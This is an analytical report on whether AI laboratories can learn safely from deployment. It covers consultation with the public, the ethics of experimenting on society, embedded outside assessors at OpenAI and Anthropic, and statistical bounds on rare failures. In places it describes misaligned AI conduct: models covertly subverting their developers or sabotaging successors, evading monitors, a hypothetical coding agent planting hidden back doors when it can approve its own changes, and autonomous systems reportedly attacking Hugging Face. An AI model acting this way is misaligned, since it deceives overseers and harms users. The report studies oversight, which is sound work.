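There is decent evidence that laboratories need to study people. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers assumed that tools that explain a model's decisions would help people work with AI. When researchers tested this, they found that explanations can make people rely on a model too much and make worse decisions. Bo and colleagues also surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most considered research with people valuable, though technical researchers tended to value it less.

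But the people in those tests revealed the problem by making mistakes, and they may never have noticed it. Users played a similar part in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), which used a reasoning model to find unknown faults from their responses in real conversations. Both cases are good reasons to watch people closely, but they don't show that a laboratory has to share decisions with them.

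The epistemic case for sharing decisions depends on people knowing things that their behaviour doesn't show, such as that they can't afford their medicine. People may also disagree with a laboratory about which problems matter. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) sees a "yawning gap" in beliefs and priorities between AI elites and everyone else. If she is right, a laboratory that chooses all the questions itself will often measure the wrong things.

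### Who is missing, and what the others can judge

Every consultation leaves people out. OpenAI's consultation required participants to read English. Usage records also leave out people who have never used the model, such as the victim of a scam written with it, and contain little about people who gave up on it after a bad experience.

Even a diverse sample can miss the people who know most about a given problem. In OpenAI's study, about 17 people rated a typical criterion. If one participant in twenty had personal experience of the problem, there would be about a 42% chance (0.95¹⁷) that a random group of 17 included none of them. A larger sample would help, but the laboratory could do better by deliberately looking for people with that experience.

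It is also doubtful whether users can judge alignment. They are probably the best judges of whether an answer was insulting or suited their circumstances. They are much less able to judge whether a confident claim about a drug is true, and they can't tell from a pleasant conversation how a model behaves when its input contains no sign of oversight. A single user also can't see an effect that appears only across millions of chats. OpenAI noted that its participants judged single answers without weighing risks such as large-scale political persuasion, and gave this as a reason for more deliberation and expert advice before making bigger changes. That is a fair reason, but it also leaves the company to decide when the public has misunderstood.

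Users may approve of behaviour that harms them, as they did with the flattering GPT-4o update. Their approval then shows that they liked the behaviour, not that it was safe. It also has little moral weight as consent, because they did not know about the harm. If the model has made someone dependent on it, that person's approval may even be a symptom of the dependence.

A laboratory should not always ignore participants' approval when its own staff see a harm. An adult who knows that a blunt chatbot upsets her may still want blunt advice, and she has a strong claim to it if nobody else suffers. The laboratory could tell participants what it has found and ask again whether they approve. If they still do, it may have misjudged the harm, or it may have to overrule them to protect others. Either way, it should report the disagreement and not count their approval as support for its lesson.

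### Society as a site of experiment

The moral argument is stronger if a release is a kind of experiment on the public. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience with its use to assess its benefits and risks. In his view, introducing such a technology is a social experiment even if no one calls it one.

Medical researchers normally ask each subject for informed consent, but van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that this rule works poorly for technology. Developers often can't identify everyone a technology will affect. Even if they could, requiring each person's consent would give everyone a veto, however large the benefit to others. And nobody can inform people about risks that are still unknown. He instead proposes sixteen conditions based on four principles of medical ethics.

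| Principle | Conditions, slightly shortened |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | (1) No other reasonable way to learn about risks and benefits; (2) monitoring that respects privacy; (3) ability and willingness to adapt or stop; (4) containment of risks; (5) deliberate scaling up, to avoid large harms and learn more; (6) flexibility, without lock-in to the technology; (7) no undermining of resilience |
| Doing good | (8) A reasonable expectation of social benefit; (9) clear responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
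| Respect for autonomy | (10) Informed subjects; (11) approval by democratically legitimate bodies; (12) subjects' influence over the experiment; (13) ability to withdraw |
| Justice | (14) Vulnerable people excluded, given extra protection or especially likely to benefit; (15) a fair distribution of hazards and benefits; (16) reversible harm or, failing that, compensation |

Van de Poel did not intend his conditions as a checklist, and he allows strong moral reasons to override one. Laboratories can meet some fairly well. They monitor their models and can withdraw them, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. They have more trouble with the conditions on autonomy. A user can withdraw by closing her account, but the victim of an AI-assisted scam has no way to withdraw. A company also can't supply democratic approval by itself, even by consulting a thousand people.

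The first condition matters most for learning from deployment. A laboratory that justifies a release by what it will learn from it has to show that it couldn't reasonably have learned this another way. Simulated deployment makes that harder to show, because it can reveal some faults before release.

Van de Poel sets a lower standard for learning than this report does. He has in mind trial and error rather than hypothesis testing, so a release could meet all sixteen conditions without establishing any particular lesson. But he also cites medical ethicists who consider valid science an ethical requirement, because an experiment has value to society only if it produces knowledge. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that cites its lessons to justify exposing people to risk has an ethical as well as a scientific reason to make sure those lessons are not post hoc.

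### The comparison with medicines

The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) asks why nobody demanded that the iPhone go through anything like the decade of trials a revolutionary cancer drug would need. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi made a similar comparison about AI in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023). Altman had called "gradual iterative deployment" the best way to address AI's safety challenges. Mizrahi imagined a pharmaceutical company saying the same about a drug with known safety problems, and thought no one would take it seriously. Drug companies have to make a case that a drug is safe and effective before selling it to the public, using trials on volunteers who have given informed consent.

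The laboratories reply, as Sheahan puts it, that "unknown unknowns" arise only once a model is put to the full range of real uses. This doesn't answer Mizrahi's objection about known faults. Releasing a model doesn't by itself repair them, and Altman doesn't explain what would in the remarks Mizrahi quotes.

The reply is much better for unknown faults, because medicine also has difficulty finding them before release. Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000 and its maker tests it on 3,000 volunteers. The chance that none of them suffers the harm is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. Researchers therefore keep studying drugs after approval, in what Mizrahi calls fourth-phase trials. Drug companies learn from deployment too, but only after the earlier phases have gone well.

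The word "gradual" means different things for drug trials and iterative deployment. A drug trial exposes more people as the evidence improves, whereas in iterative deployment the models may improve gradually while each one reaches almost everybody at once. OpenAI, for example, finished rolling out the GPT-4o update a day after starting. A release run like a drug trial would go first to informed volunteers, then to a small share of users, and then to everyone. The laboratory would decide beforehand what result would stop the release at each stage.

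In other respects, the comparison with drug approval sets too strict a standard. A drug stays the same after approval, but a laboratory may change its model every few weeks, so years of trials would produce evidence about a model that nobody used any more. A trial with a few thousand volunteers could not show what happens to schools when most pupils have a chatbot. A company can also withdraw a faulty model from its own servers within a day, though it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

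But in some ways the laboratories' position is harder to defend than that of drug companies. The risks of a drug trial usually fall on patients who agreed to take part, while the risks of a chatbot can fall on people who never used it. Laboratories can also simulate a release without exposing anyone, and drug companies have no equivalent. The analogy is a good argument for making each increase in exposure depend on evidence from the one before, though it doesn't show that laboratories should never learn from public use.

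### What would show that participants changed a conclusion

Consulting people can also make a decision look more legitimate than it is. Newton and Burgess's warning about contrived consensus applies here, and they add that researchers have often misused democratic validity to support their claims. Arnstein describes a meeting in New Haven where officials had already drawn up a proposal and asked 300 residents to vote on each part by show of hands. They asked, for instance, who was in favour of a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

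A laboratory would get the same sort of result by asking whether its models should be honest. OpenAI did better by choosing requests on which people were likely to disagree and publishing the data. But it weighed the participants' views alongside changes to its products that were already under way. If a change to the Spec matched both, outsiders can't tell whether the participants influenced it. Bo and colleagues warn against performative research with people, which they call "human-washing". A company could do this unintentionally by reporting only the cases where the public agreed with it.

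*Democracy's Compression Problem*, from Reboot Democracy, proposes standards for governments that use AI to summarise public comments. The summaries should reflect faithfully what people said, preserve disagreement, let readers trace each point to the evidence, let the people represented contest them, and connect clearly to decisions. These standards suit laboratories too, but a laboratory must also record what it believed before it asked people for their views.

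The record below uses the medicine example with invented numbers, and its form is a suggestion.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Conclusion before the consultation, with a date | Patients stop treatment because they underestimate the risks |
| What participants said, including minorities | Of 40 patients, 22 gave cost as the main reason, 11 side effects and 7 the risks |
| Conclusion afterwards | Warnings will not help most of these patients; the model should also mention cheaper options |
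| Other reasons for the change | None found; the plan for the next model included only a stronger warning |
| Participants' response to the new conclusion | 33 agreed; 7 objected that the model should not discuss prices |
| Suggestions rejected, with reasons | A list of online pharmacies, because the laboratory could not check them |
| Later result | Whether more patients who mentioned cost were still taking their medicine after three months |

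The first and fourth entries matter most because they show that the laboratory was going to do something else. The fifth lets patients point out if the laboratory has misunderstood them. The last is necessary because the patients could also be wrong.

Participants won't change every conclusion, and a laboratory shouldn't invent changes to seem responsive. But if it published ten such records and the conclusion changed in none of them, outsiders would have good reason to suspect it was asking the wrong people or asking too late.

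## Scrutiny by outsiders

Patients can tell a laboratory that it has misunderstood why they stop taking their medicine, but only critics with technical skill and access to the laboratory's records can check whether its classifier works.

Dialogic validity depends on outside critics who can see the evidence and are free to publish their disagreement. Suppose a laboratory says that retraining its model reduced dangerous medical advice. A pharmacist who has read only the announcement can say that the explanation sounds unlikely, but one who has also read the logs may notice that the laboratory replaced its classifier in the same week. If her contract lets the laboratory stop her from publishing this, readers won't hear about it, and they may trust the explanation more because an outsider reviewed it.

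Even honest insiders can need outside critics, because they may share an assumption about where to look. Anthropic, for example, noticed the gap in its search for security incidents while preparing transcripts for METR, before METR had criticised anything.

Outside criticism can also improve a method. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, it tested whether someone could retrain the model to be dangerously capable in biology or hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company ran the experiments itself and, because they were expensive, asked outsiders to review the methods instead of repeating the work. OpenAI changed its process in response. It recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers can judge its reasons.

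### The researcher-client agreement

Davison, Martinsons and Kock's first principle of canonical action research is an agreement between the researcher and the client. Both sides should agree that action research suits the situation, and the client should commit to the project. They should also specify the project's focus, each side's responsibilities, the objectives and measures, and the methods for collecting and analysing data.

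Other writers add terms that matter more when the client has something to lose. Baskerville adds freedom to publish, De Vries adds funding and editorial control, and Hult and Lennung add a shared ethical framework, which would presumably cover consent.

The two sides should settle these terms before the study begins, when neither knows whether the results will please the company and it is easier to agree on fair rules. If the company sees the report before deciding how much of it to release, it will be tempted to release only the parts it likes.

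Outside assessors, like action researchers, depend on the cooperation of an organisation that they may have to criticise, so an AI laboratory and its assessors need to settle much the same things as action researchers and their clients. The roles differ in that action researchers help the client to change something, while assessors judge what the client has done. An assessor who gives a lot of advice may end up judging its results. The table is an inference from the action research literature.

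| Term | What the laboratory and the assessor should settle |
|---|---|
| Access | Which models, records and staff the assessor may see, and who chooses them |
| Roles | Who sets the questions, and whether the assessor also helps to fix what it finds |
| Funding | Who pays for staff and computing, and whether any payment depends on the results |
| Editorial control | What the laboratory may remove from a report, for what reasons and how quickly |
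| Consent | What employees and users have agreed to let the assessor see |

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by sabotaging its successor. Many risks depend on the company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model. Evaluation awareness can also distort the results. Apollo concludes that evaluators should work inside the company with the same access as an employee. An embedded assessor is an evaluator who works inside a company under agreed terms of access and publication.

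On 12 September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he made the promise after details emerged of how OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after Anthropic had said it would set up a similar programme. Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), one of the principles gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish.

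On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside neural networks. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions, many of which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Question | Extent | Main access |
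|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Goodfire | What a model's internal activity reveals during training | A continuing collaboration | Model internals |
| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its monitors missed | One training run in the first phase | Samples of the model at different stages, transcripts and monitoring records |
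| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect faults such as deception | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |

METR's question is probably the most useful for finding out what OpenAI doesn't know, because it covers failures that OpenAI's own tools missed. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR would set its own priorities within it. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would assess OpenAI's monitors.

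Transluce has less freedom. It will see "select" evaluations, so it may be able to judge those well but not the ones OpenAI left out. Suppose a company has 40 internal tests, of which 10 are poor, and shows an assessor 8. A random 8 would include at least one poor test about 92% of the time, but the 8 the company thinks are best might include none. Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined, so readers should be able to tell if limited access became a problem.

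Goodfire is the closest of the four to an action researcher. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps debug a training run is not well placed to tell the public whether it went well.

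Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organisation nor its staff will take payment. OpenAI will cover computing costs and supply equipment and a workspace. A year earlier, OpenAI said it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined it, and that no payment depended on the results. Declining payment removes one conflict of interest, but an assessor still needs the laboratory's permission to see the next model and might hesitate to risk losing that access by writing a harsh report.

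### Editorial control

OpenAI's 2025 document includes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. The assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and OpenAI said it used this review to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. In one excerpt, the terms of the agreement were also confidential, so an assessor who thought those terms had compromised the work would presumably have needed OpenAI's permission to explain why.

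Suppose ten assessors examine a laboratory and four find serious faults. If the laboratory quietly blocks two of the four critical reports, readers see two critical reports out of eight and conclude that a quarter of the assessments found serious faults, when the true share is 40%. If the two blocked assessors could at least announce that the laboratory had stopped them from publishing, readers would know that the share was between 20% and 40%.

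The 2026 terms are much better in this respect. Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI may see the report in advance and ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, but Transluce may tell the public if the removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete findings.

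Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. This is a serious restriction, because the public has no other way to study them. Readers of the final report will learn about the released models and will have to rely on the committee to act on anything worrying about the others.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats "meta-transparency", Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, as essential to the pilot. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can judge.

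Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, also restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the monitor's logs. One engineer may be mistaken, and formal confirmation makes OpenAI answerable for the claim. But the rule also lets OpenAI hold back a true and embarrassing fact if no record of it exists. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which reduces the problem, though it probably couldn't say what.

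### The dispute over access

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks outsiders need to interview employees because they "help you find your blind spots".

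The complaint about staff matters in practice because, a few weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, over an alleged leak of confidential information to an outside safety organisation. Korbak was one of the main researchers behind OpenAI's study of simulated deployment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, an employee who followed the story could easily decide not to approach an assessor if OpenAI would have to know.

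OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These replies are a reasonable defence of a pilot, but they don't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of partners, but agrees that it falls short of the promise. He hopes OpenAI will use the pilot to move closer to what Altman promised.

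The disagreement sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Chen was also disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale sided with Apollo and judged the access insufficient to assess the claims Apollo had been asked to examine. Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). As of 5 December, the talks were continuing.

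Chen's word "initial" suggests one way to reconcile the two accounts. OpenAI may have meant to start with a small part of one model's training and add more later, while Apollo took the small part to be everything. But in November OpenAI had said the first stage of Apollo's work would cover selected models, in the plural, along with monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. If Meinke is right about the scope, even the first stage has shrunk since then. A published agreement that named the models and records would have settled the scope. The announcement's commitment covered only "selected" models and "relevant" data, terms the two sides could interpret differently.

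OpenAI listed four claims for Apollo to assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. The scope of Apollo's search matters because each claim is meant to hold in every case. A narrow search could refute a claim by finding one counterexample, but it could hardly support any of them.

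Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has attempted subversion somewhere in the company. If it did, the evidence is equally likely to be in any one of ten places, such as one stage of one model's training or one month of internal use. An assessor searches one of these places perfectly and finds nothing. The outsider's estimate should then fall to

0.30 × 0.9 / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70) = 0.27 / 0.97 ≈ 28%

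If the assessor searches nine of the ten and finds nothing, the estimate falls to 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%. The headline "Independent experts found no subversion" would be accurate in both cases.

Apollo's right to describe its limits has already been useful. Without it, outsiders might have learned about the narrow scope only from a final report, or not at all. Chen's irritation is understandable, since it is hard to negotiate with someone who comments in public. But if assessors could speak about their access only after the talks had ended, a laboratory could silence them by prolonging the talks.

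### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had more access at Anthropic, and its assessment there is already public. The assessment concerns how fast the company's research is speeding up, so it does not test a lesson drawn from deployment, but it shows what an outsider can learn by comparing a laboratory's public account of itself with its private one.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

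METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

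When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain.

Readers can examine the benchmark estimate, but not most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed this evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not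 discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that "the public got the verdict without the evidence", which is slightly too strong given the benchmark figures. But the redactions do more harm because the hidden evidence is ambiguous. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. A second evaluator with the same data might have arrived at 1.4 or 2.5. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement in a case where a second opinion would be especially useful.

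Outsiders are still better off than if they had only Anthropic's own account. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

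METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the public report understated the acceleration of research, and that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to research going 1.97 times as fast, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

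Anthropic's public sentence was probably an honest statement of its best guess, but it was equally compatible with estimates of 1.2 and 1.97, and it left out the company's own doubt. Even a careful reader could not have known this from the public version alone. An outsider had to see both documents and be free to publish the difference, and Anthropic deserves some credit for agreeing to terms that allowed this.

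### What can stay secret

AI companies have some good reasons for secrecy. If a company published exactly how its monitors work, people could use the description to evade them, and perhaps so could a future model trained on it. Logs contain users' private conversations. Publishing a training method that gives a company an advantage would soon help its competitors.

Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions fits both a safety motive and a commercial one, since a company might avoid speeding up other laboratories because it worries about a race or because it wants to stay ahead. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more, but it may not make much difference, because the evidence is equally hard to check either way. Only someone who has seen the redacted text can tell whether the company removed more than its stated reason required, so an assessor should be free to say whether the redactions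 seemed excessive.

A laboratory could publish the evidence for most lessons from deployment while keeping sensitive technical details secret. In the fraud example, it would not have to reveal which words trigger the filter. Readers mainly need to know when the laboratory made its prediction, what it predicted, how it chose the comparison group and what happened, and this information would not help a fraudster much.

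When evidence is too sensitive to publish in full, one option is to let an outsider write both a private and a public report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically and did not tie it to model releases, so a company can't avoid scrutiny by keeping a model internal. The weakness is that the companies decide what the public sees, so readers need to know what the companies held back.

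Publication can also be delayed. A company needs time to repair a security hole before anyone describes it, which is a fair reason for OpenAI's principle about fixing problems first. The delay should have a fixed length, or a company could postpone publication by never finishing the repair. One of OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts set such a limit by ending confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Two years is a long time for AI, but someone could still use the information to check whether the company's earlier account was accurate.

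A laboratory could also commit to a prediction before revealing it. It would write the prediction in a file, run the file through a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publish only the string. With a well-designed function, it should be infeasible to construct a different file that gives the same string. When the laboratory later releases the file, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text has not changed.

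If the file contained only a forecast speed-up between 1.00 and 3.00, to two decimal places, a competitor could try all 201 possible files in an instant. The laboratory can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file. A laboratory could also mislead outsiders by sealing ten different forecasts and opening only the one that came true. To rule this out, it would have to number its sealed records and commit to opening every one by a stated date. Leaving a copy with an outside evaluator would also help, because the evaluator could check straight away that the prediction was specific enough to be proved wrong.

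A sealed record proves only that someone wrote a particular text by a particular date. It can't show that the laboratory's data are accurate or that nobody had already seen the results. Someone from outside the laboratory still has to look at the logs to check those things.

### What incident-reporting laws add

All these arrangements depend on the laboratory's consent, but California and New York have passed laws that make some disclosure compulsory. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours. Both laws require developers to publish their safety frameworks. California's also protects whistleblowers, who may know about things that assessors are not allowed to see.

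Laws that require incident reports help counter selective disclosure, because companies must tell officials about their worst failures whether or not they have learned anything from them. But these laws cover only a small part of what a laboratory might claim to have learned. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, would probably not have counted as a critical incident. And a report written within 72 hours can establish what happened and when, but it will seldom contain a tested explanation.

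## What deployment cannot show

Even if an outside assessor confirms that a laboratory reported a release honestly and tested its explanation properly, the lesson is still about that release. Laboratories want to use such lessons to make the next, stronger model safe. OpenAI believes that if AI progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

For deployment to teach a laboratory enough, four things have to be true:

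1. The failures that matter occur in ordinary use.
2. Someone notices them.
3. People survive them and can repair the damage.
4. The lessons hold for stronger systems.

This argument is a reconstruction, and no laboratory seems to have made it in quite this form. It works fairly well for the sycophantic GPT-4o update, since the flattery appeared in ordinary use and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Only the lessons for stronger systems are still in doubt.

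A coding agent might build a secret back door into its customers' software, but only when it has permission to approve its own changes. Customers could use this agent happily for a year without anyone discovering the problem.

### Failures too rare to see

Laboratories can miss rare failures in deployment because they study only samples of conversations. People usually expect failures to appear in use because there are so many conversations. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will happen about 100 times in a billion. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulated release of a million conversations would probably miss a failure this rare. Even the full 1.3 million conversations in their study of OpenAI's models would have only about a 12% chance of including one.

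They suggest that future simulations could include more of the riskiest conversations and then correct for the bias. Suppose the coding agent has permission to approve its own changes in one conversation in 1,000, and it plants a back door in one in 10,000 of those, or one in ten million overall. If the laboratory took all 1.3 million conversations from the risky group, it could expect about 130 back doors. It would then divide the rate it found by 1,000 to get the overall rate.

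This addresses the problem of rarity well, as long as the laboratory already suspects that the permission matters. Williams and colleagues add that it would not be enough for failures that depend on new abilities, if old conversations give the model too little opportunity to use those abilities.

### What a clean record is worth

In the 1990s some surgeons reported keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication can be possible even if it has not happened yet. They recommended taking about 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* independent trials without a failure.

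The rule comes from asking how high the failure rate *p* could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 1.3 million conversations, the bound is about 2.3 failures per million. If the model then had a billion conversations, the clean record would still allow some 2,300 failures. (OpenAI's 1.3 million conversations contained plenty of ordinary faults, so the calculation applies only to some more serious failure that nobody found in them.)

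Even this bound is too optimistic unless several conditions hold. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists them for engineers inferring a program's reliability from its history. The engineers have to show that one failure does not make another more or less likely, that they detected every failure, and that future inputs will have the same distribution as past ones. They also need very high assurance that nothing unnoticed in the program's surroundings affected the results.

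Only about 700,000 of OpenAI's 1.3 million conversations were with GPT-5.4. The table shows how the bound for that model changes when other conditions also fail. The detection rate and the degree of dependence are invented.

| Assumption | Upper bound per million | Failures allowed in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million independent conversations with one model, every failure detected | 2.3 | 2,300 |
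| Only 700,000 of them are with the model in question | 4.3 | 4,300 |
| The monitor also misses four failures in five | 21 | 21,000 |
| Each user's conversations also resemble one another | 43 | 43,000 |

For the last row, suppose that each user contributes 11 conversations and that any two conversations from the same user have a correlation of 0.1. Statisticians would then divide the sample size by 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, so 700,000 conversations provide roughly as much information as 350,000 independent ones.

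A more dangerous kind of dependence arises because all copies of the model have the same weights, so a single condition could make all of them fail. If nobody in the sample gave the coding agent permission to approve its own changes, the sample contains no trials of that condition, however many conversations the laboratory checked.

Ladkin gives two examples from conventional software. Some critical programs have a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. A customer could see a long record without failures, use the program in nearly the same way, and have it fail repeatedly because the new use occasionally includes that combination. In the other example, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. No amount of use in places with good GPS reception would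 have revealed the dependence.

Conditions also change because laboratories repair the faults they find. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could make the program worse by any amount. A record from before the repair therefore can't establish how reliable the program is afterwards. To be confident in the repair, engineers have to run the new version for a long time. Retraining a model can change far more of its behaviour than a typical software repair, so a laboratory has at least as much reason to collect a new record after retraining.

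Trial and error also becomes less productive as it goes on. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults tend to appear first, so later repairs remove rarer ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A laboratory that improves its model release by release should similarly expect quick progress on common faults and very slow progress on rare ones.

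The 2,300 failures may not happen, since the true failure rate could be zero. The figure 3/*n* is an upper bound on that rate and a poor estimate of it. Suppose one model has had no observed failures in 1.3 million conversations and a newer one has had none in 100,000. The newer model's bound is 13 times as high only because it has had fewer conversations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that using such bounds in later decisions, in an effort to be conservative, may backfire. It recommends using all the available information about how likely the event is and being candid about the uncertainty.

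That advice helps a laboratory with good independent evidence, such as experiments on what makes an agent plant back doors. Without such evidence, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. A uniform prior and a Jeffreys prior, two standard ways to represent ignorance before seeing the data, give average estimates of the failure rate of about 1/*n* and 0.5/*n* after a clean record. For the billion conversations, that means about 770 or 385 expected failures, and the data can't show which is right.

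### Failures nobody notices

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth is the best-known critic of relying on trial and error for alignment. His 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that people will probably survive if they can see problems and keep fixing them, so the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones where this process fails. Max Harms's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* examines Wentworth's reasons why it might fail. Two of them involve failures that nobody notices during deployment.

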